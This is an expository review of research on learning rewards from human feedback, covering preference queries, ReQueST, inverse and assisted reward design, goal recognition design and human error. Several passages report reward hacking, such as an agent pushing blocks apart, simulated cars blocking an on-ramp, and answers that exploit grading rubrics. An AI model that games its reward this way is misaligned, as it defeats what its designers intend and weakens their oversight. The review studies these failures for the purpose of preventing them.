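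The doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) tested this method on a simulated person whose reward had five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, keeping speed, keeping a steady heading and avoiding collisions. After 200 questions, the learned weights were close to the true ones. The learner improved much faster than one that did not select its questions, and faster than one that chose questions from a fixed list.

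The advantage over the fixed list disappeared in a second test, where a question could be any difference in features, even one no car could produce. Composing new scenes therefore helps because real trajectories must obey the car's dynamics, and a fixed list of them covers the possibilities poorly. Learning was also faster overall without the dynamics restriction, so part of the difficulty is building a scene that produces the ideal question.

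Sadigh also ran a study with people. The learner started from a shared reference distribution over the weights, and each person answered 10 questions. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving based on their learned weights, slightly altered weights and very different weights. They preferred the driving based on their learned weights. However, most people's learned weights were very similar, so the study does not show that the method can learn an individual's preferences. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limited features and simulator, but the shared starting point and the small number of questions may also have contributed.

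Later work suggests that people simply agree about ordinary driving. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), people's driving preferences were again very close to each other, and about 70 questions were enough to learn safe and sensible driving. In the paper's tossing task, preferences varied with the target each person had in mind. Random questions performed poorly because many were redundant, and computing the best question one at a time was slow, so the method selects questions in batches.

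*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) avoids this computation by preparing 7,000 questions in advance from 40 driving environments and 19 plausible rewards. Every trajectory is optimal under one of those rewards, so people are in effect comparing whole rewards. This keeps the trajectories sensible, which matters because the most informative question can be very hard to answer, as *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns. But people see only behavior that one of the 19 rewards would produce.

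### Labeling behavior that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which a person judges imaginary behavior. The paper illustrates it with the trolley problem, where a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it onto a track with fewer. In everyday situations one track is empty, so a driver who minimizes deaths and a driver who refuses to redirect harm do the same thing. ReQueST would generate the rare situation in which they act differently, so the person could judge it without waiting for it to happen.

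The learner first explores at random and trains a model that predicts what follows from each action. It then uses this model to invent short runs, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction becomes the reward. Finally, an agent uses the reward and the predictive model to plan its actions. The learner invents runs with four different objectives:

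- **Uncertainty:** the networks disagree most about how to label the run, so the answer is likely to change them.
- **High predicted reward:** the run looks excellent to the learner. If the person disagrees, the learner has found a way in which an agent could exploit its reward.
- **Low predicted reward:** the run looks terrible, which provides examples of danger that ordinary behavior rarely includes.
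- **Novelty:** the run is as different as possible from those the person has already labeled.

Each invented run maximizes

objective + λ × log P(run)

where P(run) is how likely the predictive model considers the run. A small λ allows strange situations, and a large one keeps them realistic.

One test was a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left during training but in the upper right, close to the trap, when the researchers tested the learned reward. A standard learner, which received labels only for runs it could carry out from the training start, almost never encountered the trap. In the test, its agent never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75% of the time, while ReQueST's agent avoided the trap entirely. At first, ReQueST's learner also gave high reward to moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal. Its high-reward runs therefore went to the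 upper-right corner, and the simulated person labeled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent acted.

Reddy and colleagues deliberately designed this map so that the standard learner would miss the trap. A learner that could ask about random positions anywhere on the map is therefore a better comparison. ReQueST also learned faster than this learner, but by a much smaller margin. The same happened in a test with images of handwritten digits. Choosing the questions mattered more in a car-racing game, where ReQueST clearly scored higher than a learner that asked about random drives.

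No single objective was the most useful in every task. Leaving out uncertainty hurt most on the map, while leaving out low predicted reward hurt most in the racing game, where cars rarely left the road unless the learner looked for such cases. Seeking novelty helped at first with the digits but later led to wasted questions. The best value of λ also varied. On the map, the learner needed unrealistic jumps to reach the trap, but in the racing game realistic runs worked best.

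Programs that knew the true reward supplied all the labels. When Reddy and colleagues tested the map and digit rewards under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the standard learners, and sometimes did worse. Asking about invented situations is a poor use of questions if the agent will only face familiar ones.

### A 3D test with human feedback

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with data from people. An agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

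Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. One contractor then watched 500 short clips generated by this network from random actions and, for each clip, drew a curve showing how good every moment was. In a second round, one contractor did the same for 200 clips that the learner had designed to have the highest or lowest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the uncertainty and novelty objectives. The two rounds of drawing took 10 hours, compared with 160 for the exploration.

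In the version with the edge, training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. But the ordinary agent ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average and an agent that moved at random ate one.

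In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal that the ordinary agent received. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It learned its reward from the contractors' curves, which marked the blocks as dangerous.

The experiment shows that people can give useful feedback on imagined scenes, but it is weaker evidence that a learner can discover what people want. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors what to reward (getting closer to an apple) and what to penalize (being near an edge or a block). They also programmed a bonus for eating an apple, because an agent trained on the curves alone would have learned to stand next to one. None of their four baselines used feedback on random clips alone, so it is unclear how much the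 200 designed clips helped. The agent's performance showed no noticeable improvement after about 250 curves.

The method also depends on people recognizing danger in advance. Someone watching a robot near a cliff can mark the approach as bad, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest having the robot practice with plastic cups. They offer no similar remedy for an agent that tampers with its reward in ways people can't recognize, which they say will require better methods of human oversight.

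## Experiments with engineers who revise a reward on edge cases

A written reward reflects only the situations its engineer has seen or thought of. A learner given those situations can infer which parts of the intended reward are still uncertain. It can then show the engineer an environment that helps resolve the uncertainty before the agent encounters a similar one in deployment.

### A written reward as evidence

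*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward favors short routes that stay off the grass. Her reward doesn't penalize lava, so when the robot later comes across some, it drives straight into it.

*Inverse reward design* treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for the environments that Alice had in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior there:

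P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the resulting behavior)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The behavior is what the robot would do in the training environment if it maximized the written reward, and its value is what it would earn under the intended reward. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula again, with the rewards Alice could have written as the options. Each term in the sum over options requires planning the robot's behavior under a different reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a random sample.

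Suppose two candidates for the intended reward differ only in the value of a step on lava, which is 0 in one and −100 in the other. The training environment has no lava, so any behavior there has the same value under both. Alice was therefore equally likely to write her reward whichever candidate was correct, and her reward provides no evidence about the value of lava. It does provide evidence about grass, because it would have been a poor choice if the intended reward strongly favored grass.

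To account for this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and score each step by the most pessimistic one, so it avoids terrain that some plausible reward heavily penalizes. Maximizing the average of the candidates would ignore how much they disagree.

In their simulations, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava far better than one that took the written reward literally. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and the target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers supplied all the written rewards themselves, so the simulations do not test whether the formula describes real engineers.

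### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, because it can't tell good surprises from bad ones without asking.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward depends only on the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she stops revising the reward. It still has no penalty for overnight flights, because the program never made a mistake that reminded her of them.

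In their method, Alice sees a small set of rewards and chooses the one that would work best in the training environment. One such set has two rewards, both of which ignore layovers. The first would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the second reveals that she dislikes overnight flights. If she could choose from every possible reward, she would pick one that leads to buying the $7 flight, and the learner would find out nothing about how she ranks the others.

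The learner picks each set of rewards by information gain. In simulations with 20 questions, sets chosen this way led to much lower regret in new environments than random sets did. Even random small sets did better than the full list of rewards after as few as five questions, although larger sets worked better for the first question. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features, as with sliders on a screen, while the others stay fixed. Programs answered all the questions, and the learner was given the noise level of their answers.

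The method cannot solve the original lava problem, because Alice still chooses between rewards in an environment without lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggested fixing this by designing new environments.

### One round of assisted reward design

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the learner choose the environment for the engineer's next revision of the reward. Their test case is a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway, where there are also two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features: speed, steering and acceleration effort, position in the lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and staying on the road. Moving the other cars and the cones produces about 274,000 development environments.

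A round goes as follows:

1. The engineer writes weights that make the car drive well in the environments chosen so far.
2. The learner updates its posterior, which it stores as 500 *particles*. Each particle is one candidate set of weights. The learner calculates how likely the engineer would have been to write the new reward if that candidate were the intended one. It then draws 500 particles from the old ones in proportion to these likelihoods, so likely candidates multiply and unlikely ones disappear.
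3. The learner draws 64 of the development environments at random.
4. For every particle in every one of these environments, it plans the car's best trajectory. It uses the results to estimate how much a revision in each environment would reduce its uncertainty.
5. It shows the engineer the environment with the highest information gain, and the engineer revises the weights.

Step 4 involves 500 × 64 = 32,000 planning problems. The researchers' cloud machine could solve about 158 per second in large batches, so a proposal took about four minutes. Solving them one at a time, at 2.57 per second, would take three and a half hours. Batching was possible because each trajectory had only 10 time steps and the car followed simple equations. The method would be impractical if every particle required training an agent by trial and error, and He and Dragan leave that problem open.

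The particles are also a coarse approximation. Even a grid with three values for each of the six weights would need 729 particles. To save more computation, the learner looks only one revision ahead and assumes the engineer's next reward will be exactly the intended one.

The engineer can revise in two ways. In joint mode, the new reward has to work in every environment so far. In independent mode, it has to work only in the latest one, and the learner combines the separate rewards into one posterior.

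Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) introduced independent mode, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They tested it with 30 people on grid mazes and 60 on a simulated robot arm. On average, independent mode took 51% less time than writing a single reward for all the environments and led to 70% less regret in held-out environments. The researchers showed participants the desired route, so the experiment measured how well people can write a reward for known behavior.

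In a follow-up with 80 people that is more relevant to choosing environments, Ratner and colleagues varied how many different rewards would produce the desired route. When only a few would, people took longer, but the rewards they wrote led to lower regret in other environments. The most informative environments for a learner may therefore also be the hardest for the engineer.

### Simulated engineers and the nearly empty road

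He and Dragan first tested their method with simulated engineers who made nine revisions. They compared choosing environments by information gain with choosing them at random and with choosing the most difficult ones. Their difficulty score adds up 1/distance for every other car and cone at the start, so crowded scenes score highest.

The learner had lower regret in held-out environments when it chose environments by information gain, and the difference was statistically significant in both joint and independent mode. The held-out environments placed the other cars closer to the merging car, which should, if anything, have helped the learner that practiced on difficult scenes. The posterior average also produced better driving than the engineer's latest written reward, so part of the benefit came from treating the written reward as evidence of the intended reward.

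The learner's model of the engineer was mildly misspecified in this test. It used β = 1, but the simulated engineers had a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, so they were at least ten times noisier than the model assumed. The formula was otherwise correct.

One environment the learner proposed had only two other cars on the road, but the current reward made the merging car crash. A difficulty score would rank this scene as easy. The score depends only on starting positions, so it is the same for every reward and can't show that a particular set of weights fails there. The most difficult scenes were often similar to each other, and earlier revisions had probably fixed the problems they exposed.

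Choosing environments by information gain exposed such failures, even though the method does not optimize for them. Relative to their average regret in the held-out environments, the learner's current candidates had higher regret in the environments chosen by information gain than in those chosen by the other two methods. A rule that maximizes regret would target failures directly, but He and Dragan did not test one.

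### The study with 14 robotics experts

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university, UC Berkeley, and ran the sessions over video calls. The experts had 10 minutes to get used to the features. They then designed a reward over four rounds with each of the three selection methods, from three random starting points. The order of the methods varied between people. This makes 36 designs, though the paper does not make clear whether each expert produced all 36.

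Nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly or backing up
- steering or accelerating too sharply
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

When experts designed rewards on environments chosen by information gain, those rewards led to the fewest violations in held-out environments. The experts also watched and rated the driving that their current reward produced in each proposed environment. They rated the driving worse in environments chosen by information gain than in those chosen by the difficulty score.

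Violation counts are a poor substitute for the intended reward. A car that tailgates or barely misses another car breaks none of the criteria, while one that brakes hard to avoid an accident may break one. Some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures had no violations. He and Dragan therefore conclude that a learner should not choose environments by counting violations. The same argument weakens their main result, because a reward that leads to fewer violations might still make the car tailgate. The ratings are closer to what the experts wanted, but they apply to the proposed environments, so they do not show that the final rewards were better.

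The study is also small, and He and Dragan report no significance test. The experts worked at the same institution as the researchers and may be better than most engineers at adjusting the weights to correct a bad maneuver. The task was simple, since the other cars never changed speed and the researchers supplied all six features. An earlier version of the paper, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2020), used 11 features, which made the reward harder to write, but He and Dragan answered the questions themselves, without knowing which method had chosen each environment.

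The study doesn't include a comparison with experts who choose their own test environments, which would be the most useful one to add. An engineer who has just watched the car cut a corner would probably not test it next in a random scene or the most crowded one. The results support choosing environments by information gain over two simple rules, but they can't show how much the method adds to an engineer's judgment.

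The study also did not test whether real engineers fit the formula, which assumes that they judge a reward by the behavior it produces. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts at work and found that they typically weigh how good each action is in each state. Agents maximize total reward over time, so rewards written this way can favor behavior that the expert doesn't want. A learner that treats such a reward as nearly optimal evidence would draw the wrong conclusion about what the expert wants.

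### Newer work on revising rewards

Even with feedback, revising a reward by hand is laborious. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander to match the preferences of another person, who had compared pairs of recorded landings. Six practitioners saw a score between −1 and 1 for how well their current weights agreed with those comparisons, and the other five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the score and 20% when they had not, a difference that was just statistically significant. Practitioners who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not. Because the recordings never changed, weights could get a perfect score and still fail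 in a situation that no recording covered.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the engineer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. In one of their simulations, the written reward is the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow them down. The method collects comparisons between runs of the current agent and runs of a reference policy, and mainly lowers the reward of behavior that the written reward scored too high. Across four simulations, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. Programs made the comparisons in these experiments. The method also doesn't design new environments, so it can correct only failures that occur in existing ones.

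Language models can revise rewards in place of engineers. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes reward code for grid puzzles, an agent trains on it briefly, and the model revises the code up to three times after seeing the results. One early reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it. With revisions, success rose from 58% to 98% in a puzzle with a key and a locked door, and from 31% to 87% in a harder one. But the revising model had also received a list of common mistakes. When models that wrote the code only once received the same guidance, none of six comparisons showed a significant benefit from revising. *CRAFT* (2025), in which one model explains why a reward failed and another rewrites it, reports that three revisions were enough in tasks for several robots. In the grid puzzles, a program could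 check whether the agent had reached the goal, so the language model had to find a reward that teaches a known task, which is easier than finding out what a person wants.

For written answers, the reward is often a *rubric*, a checklist that a language model uses to grade them. A rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes flawed answers that satisfy the current rubric, a second confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. Grading with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative. When the first model wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%. Both versions revised the rubric after seeing test answers,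 so the difference is fairly direct evidence that the choice of edge cases matters.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, use a similar loop to train models on medical questions. They counted a pair of question and rubric as exploitable unless an honest answer outscored the exploiting one by at least 0.20. By this strict standard, nearly 99% of the model-written pairs were exploitable. For the smaller of two models, the full method scored 10.9 points higher on a medical benchmark than training on unrevised rubrics, but the exploiting answers accounted for only 2.7 of those points, and the rest came from other changes to the training loop. The method stops after two repairs, and some rubrics go into training even though the attacker can still beat them.

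In both systems, a language model decides which answers are bad, with no person involved. If the model labels a good answer as flawed, the revised reward will contain that mistake.

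## Experiments that redesign environments to reveal people's goals early

In *goal recognition*, an observer infers an agent's goal from the first part of its behavior. For example, a kitchen robot can help a cook only if it knows which dish the cook is making before the dish is ready. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed changing the environment in advance so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Their example is an airport where staff want to know early whether a passenger is heading for a domestic or an international flight. A well-placed barrier can make the two groups separate near the entrance without making anyone walk further.

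The observer has a short list of possible goals, so the problem is easier than learning a reward. But researchers can assign goals to people and then check whether a redesigned environment reveals more about those goals.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren and colleagues define an environment's *worst-case distinctiveness* as the largest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal. They assume that the agent always takes a shortest route, that the outcome of every action is certain, and that the observer sees every step. Under these assumptions, the worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest series of opening steps shared by shortest routes to two different goals.

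Pozanco, Fraga Pereira and Borrajo (2024) illustrate this in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* with a 5 by 5 grid. A walker starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals are the top corners. Each corner is six steps away, four up and two to the side. A walker who goes straight up the middle column stays on a shortest route to both corners for four steps before having to turn towards one of them, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

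Blocking the cell directly above the start forces the first step to go left or right, and every shortest route begins with a step toward the side its corner is on. The first step therefore reveals the goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, while both corners are still six steps away. Blocking the center of the grid instead would leave one ambiguous step.

The same techniques can also hide a goal. Pozanco and colleagues remove four moves from this grid, which forces the walker to take four steps before the observer can learn anything about its goal. An ordinary CoinRun level hides the goal unintentionally, because the coin and the end of the level lie in the same direction.

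Keren and colleagues accept only changes that leave every goal as close as before. Among the best of these, they choose the one that removes the fewest actions. To calculate the worst-case distinctiveness, they imagine two agents that start together, head for different goals and get a small discount for every step they share. In the grid, a discount of 0.1 per step saves 0.4 over four shared steps. That is too little to make up for a detour, so the optimal joint plan keeps both agents on shortest routes and separates them as late as possible. A second algorithm considers removing only actions on the longest ambiguous route, because removing any others can't shorten it.

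On standard planning problems, this search found an improvement in 47% of cases in one grid domain and 21% in another, but in only 14% of delivery problems and 9% of block-stacking problems. Some searches ran out of time, so these figures may understate how often improvement is possible. Still, a designer who refuses to make any route longer can often do little to improve the environment. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) give the observer more freedom by letting it change the environment while the agent is moving.

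### When the walker wastes steps

The guarantee in the 5-by-5 grid holds only if people take shortest routes. The table shows what happens if they don't.

| | Open grid | One cell blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Most steps without revealing the goal, shortest routes only | 4 | 0 |
| Most steps without revealing the goal, up to two wasted steps | 6 | 6 |
| Observer's chance of guessing right after one step, noisy walker | 70% | 88% |

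In the second row, the walker may take eight steps instead of six. Blocking the cell then achieves nothing by this measure, because the walker can still go left, up three times, right and up again to reach the middle of the top row, two steps from either corner.

The third row assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step. In the open grid, this walker goes up first 47% of the time, which gives the observer no information about the goal. With the cell blocked, the first step is always evidence, and it points toward the correct corner 88% of the time. An average over likely behavior is therefore a better guide than the worst case for people who make mistakes.

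In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), Keren and colleagues extended their measure to agents that stray from the shortest route, deliberately or naively. A later model by Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), summarized on Yeoh Lab's *goal recognition* page, lets agents take up to a fixed number of suboptimal actions.

Robotics researchers have used probabilities instead. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) rearranges a workspace shared by a person and a robot. The robot estimates how probable each goal is from how efficiently the person is moving toward it. It compares the person's movement so far, plus the most efficient way to finish, with the most efficient route from the start. The smaller the difference, the more probable the goal. An arrangement gets a high score if the person's actual goal is much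 more probable than the others, and a penalty if the robot's best guess is wrong. A related paper, *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023), adds virtual obstacles that the person sees through an augmented-reality display.

### A network that predicts ambiguity

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, argue that a limit on the number of mistakes is a poor description of people, who often go wrong in systematic ways. Their method accepts any model of behavior. (They published a revised version in 2025 as *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*.)

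The method generates 150,000 random grids. For each one, it runs the behavior model toward each of the two goals and counts how many opening steps the two runs share. It then trains a neural network to predict this count from the grid's layout. On 13-by-13 grids with optimal agents, the network's mean squared error was about 0.18, so a typical prediction was off by roughly 0.4 steps.

To redesign a grid, a program tries to minimize

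predicted worst-case distinctiveness + λ × (cost of the changes − budget)

The network's gradient estimates how a change to each cell would affect the prediction. The program makes the change with the largest estimated benefit, skipping any that are impossible (such as blocking a cell that is already blocked), and repeats until further changes stop helping. A larger λ penalizes changes more heavily, so the program makes fewer of them.

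Their count uses a single route to each goal, whereas Keren and colleagues consider every shortest route. In the 5-by-5 grid, the count is 4 if the model goes up whenever it can and 0 if it goes sideways first. The result therefore depends on how the model chooses between equally good routes, so a realistic model is important.

Kasumba and colleagues used three models:

- **Optimal:** the agent takes a shortest route.
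- **Present-biased:** the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), with k = 8 in the test. A goal worth 10 then counts for 0.20 from six steps away and 0.15 from eight. A reward of 1 on the next cell counts for 0.11, so the agent will add two steps to its route to collect it. Agents with different goals may make the same detour, which hides where they are going.
- **Human-trained:** a neural network predicts each move from recordings of people.

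With optimal agents on 6-by-6 grids, the method did about as well as an exhaustive search and took 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13-by-13 grids, neither the exhaustive search nor the algorithm from 2014 could finish any grid within an hour. The new method reduced the worst-case distinctiveness further than a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, and for large budgets it was at least three times faster.

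They also tested it on a one-player version of Overcooked, a video game about preparing meals. The observer has to recognize which of two soups the cook is making, and the designer can move the ingredients, the pot and other objects. For example, if the onions and tomatoes are side by side, the cook's first steps are the same for either soup, but if they are on opposite sides of the kitchen, the first step may be enough to identify the soup. The method again worked better than the greedy search, as it did with present-biased agents on 6-by-6 grids. The Overcooked test shows that the method can handle a larger set of possible changes, but not that it works for human cooks, because the cook was always a program that acted optimally.

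### Two experiments with online workers

Researchers in goal recognition design often write about people but test their methods only on programs. In *Solving Navigation-Based Goal Recognition Design Problems with Action Graphs*, for example, Harman and Simoens aim to make humans reveal their goals sooner, but they tested their method on computed shortest plans. Kasumba and colleagues instead ran experiments with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The main text of the 2024 version of their paper reports 200 workers for each of two experiments, while the appendix reports 200 in total.

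The first experiment collected data for the human-trained model. Each worker played 15 games on random 6-by-6 grids, moving one cell at a time from a start to a goal. The researchers trained the model on about 70,000 moves by 160 workers and tested it on 20 other workers. It predicted 84% of their moves, compared with 71% for the model that assumes a shortest route.

Kasumba and colleagues conclude that people deviate significantly from optimal behavior. Some of the apparent deviations may be harmless, because a different but equally short route counts as an error if the model predicts only one. But the workers' 70,000 moves average about 29 per game, and no two cells in an open 6-by-6 grid are more than 10 steps apart. Unless the workers played more games than the paper reports, many must have wandered or clicked carelessly.

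For the second experiment, the researchers generated 30 new grids and prepared four versions of each:

1. the original grid
2. a greedy redesign based on the human-trained model
3. a redesign by the new method, assuming optimal behavior
4. a redesign by the new method, based on the human-trained model

The redesigns could make at most 20 changes. Each worker received one version at random and played all 30 grids in it. Each grid had two possible goals, one of which was assigned to the worker at random. The worker saw only that goal, and the other looked like a blocked cell.

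To compare the versions, the researchers then paired workers who had different goals in the same grid and counted how many of their actions overlapped. They also gave the first k moves of each worker to a program that started with even odds on the two goals, updated those odds with Bayes' rule and guessed the worker's goal.

In the fourth version, workers with different goals overlapped least, and the program identified their goals most accurately. The 2024 version of the paper presents these results as curves over the number of observed moves. Its text does not give the average number of steps saved, the gain in accuracy or a significance test, so the evidence is stronger for the ranking of the four versions than for the size of the benefit.

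The third and fourth versions differ only in their behavior model, so comparing them suggests that a more realistic model of people leads to more revealing environments, and that the benefit does not come from the search method alone. The overlap between workers is better evidence for this than the results from the program that guessed goals, because the overlap comes directly from what people did. The program relied on the same human-trained model as the fourth version's design, which may have given that version an advantage.

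The redesigns were also large. A 6-by-6 grid has 36 cells, so 20 changes can affect more than half of it. The budget limits the number of changes, but unlike Keren and colleagues' approach, it doesn't require every goal to stay as close as before. An airport or a kitchen could rarely be rebuilt that much, and people might object if the changes made their routes longer.

### From a list of goals to a reward

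The experiments support the basic idea behind environment design for reward learning. People with different goals behave more differently in some environments than in others, and a program can use a model of human behavior to find environments where the differences are larger. But the workers did not have to decide what they wanted or how much of one thing to give up for another.

Ambiguity is also less harmful when the goal is a destination. An observer who waits long enough will see the walker arrive, so redesigning the grid only reveals the destination sooner. In reward learning, two rewards can fit a complete demonstration equally well, and then watching to the end doesn't show which one was intended.

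Worst-case distinctiveness stops being useful when the possible rewards form a continuous range. Suppose an observer wants to know how much a person dislikes stepping on a rug. Someone who finds a rug step 2 times as bad as a floor step and someone who finds it 2.001 times as bad will take the same route in almost any room. The longest ambiguous series of steps is then the whole route, however the designer arranges the furniture. The designer needs a measure that improves as the range narrows, such as information gain, or one that isn't affected much by differences too small to matter, such as regret.

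Long or changing lists of goals are difficult even for goal recognition. According to *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most traditional methods work with a fixed set of goals in one environment and have to start again when the set changes, which makes them impractical for a continuous range of goals. People also change their minds halfway through a task. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) gives the example of a cook chopping vegetables, which could be for a salad or a stew. If the cook switches from one to the other, the observer has to work out which earlier actions are still relevant.

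*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) is closer to reward learning. In it, a leader who sees only part of a follower's behavior chooses incentives that make different types of follower act differently. Varying an incentive can show how much a person would give up for something, as the learner did by varying the job's reward in repeated IRL.

A design that reveals the destination can hide the rest of the reward. Pozanco and colleagues also redesign the 5-by-5 grid so that the walker's first step reveals its whole plan. They remove three moves, which leaves only one shortest route to each corner. If one of the removed routes had crossed a rug, the observer could no longer learn from the walker's choice whether the rug mattered to it.

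## Human error in unfamiliar designed environments

Ordinary demonstrations will usually have already separated the candidate rewards that ordinary situations can separate. The environments that can separate the rest are therefore often strange to the person who has to act in them. People in a strange environment may misjudge what their actions do, plan badly or fail to notice an option, and a learner that doesn't account for such mistakes will treat them as preferences. But a revealing environment can also be familiar, like the nearly empty road that exposed a bad reward in He and Dragan's simulations.

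### When more demonstrations make the learner more wrong

Take the CoinRun level with the coin on the left again. Because the learner assumes that players make the better move 95% of the time, each step left multiplies the odds of "get the coin" by 19 and each step right divides them by 19. Now suppose that every player wants the coin, but a share q of them misread the level and go right, perhaps because the coin was at the right end of every level they have played. On average, each demonstration changes the natural logarithm of the odds by

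(1 − q) × ln 19 − q × ln 19 = (1 − 2q) × ln 19

At q = 0.4 this is +0.59, so the learner still moves toward the intended reward, but much more slowly than it predicts. At q = 0.6 it is −0.59. Twenty demonstrations would then typically include 12 steps right and 8 steps left, giving the learner odds of about 130,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong reward. When more than half of the players misread the level, more data increases the learner's confidence in the wrong reward.

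Small samples are risky even when q is below one half. At q = 0.4, there is a 32% chance that at least three of five players go right, and the learner then gives "go right" a probability of at least 0.95. The risk is greater if one person provides all the demonstrations, because someone who has misread the level once will probably misread it again.

The table shows the average change in log-odds per demonstration when the players want the coin. It includes a mildly unusual level where players make the better move 80% of the time and the learner knows this.

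| Level | What the learner expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, coin at the right end | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly unusual | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Strange, 40% of players misread it | 2.65 | 0.59 |
| Strange, 60% of players misread it | 2.65 | −0.59 |

A learner that looks for the most informative level picks the strange one, although it would learn more from the mildly unusual one.

Error rates near one half are plausible. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou and Eiben (2025) asked 26 people to steer a simulated robot arm with a joystick and push a cube past an obstacle to a target. After up to five minutes of practice, each person had to give ten successful demonstrations from starting positions chosen by an algorithm. For half of the participants, the algorithm chose the positions where it was most uncertain. For the other half, it chose positions close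 to the target at first, then gradually further away. The median number of failed attempts was 11 in the first group and 5 in the second, so a typical participant in the first group failed more often than they succeeded. The first group also took about two and a half times as long.

Starting near the target makes the task both easier and more familiar, so the results don't show which of the two helped. Hou and Eiben also specified the reward instead of learning it. The robot received 1,000 points for reaching the target and lost 1,000 for touching the obstacle, so they could discard the failed attempts. A reward learner can't filter attempts this way, because it can't tell whether a person hit the obstacle by accident or didn't mind hitting it.

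### False beliefs about the dynamics

A person who misunderstands the controls can act sensibly given their beliefs and still seem to want something other than what they actually want. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) simulated such a person on a 49-cell grid by scrambling the buttons, so that pressing "left" might move the person down. A standard learner, which assumed that the person knew how the buttons really worked, could not recover the reward.

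Their method has two stages. The learner first watches the person attempt tasks whose goals it knows, and infers what dynamics the person would have to believe in for those attempts to make sense. It then uses these believed dynamics to interpret behavior when the goal is unknown. In the simulation this recovered accurate rewards, while inferring the beliefs and the reward together worked much worse. The first stage needs several known goals, because with only one the learner could explain any behavior by supposing that the person expected every button to lead to that goal.

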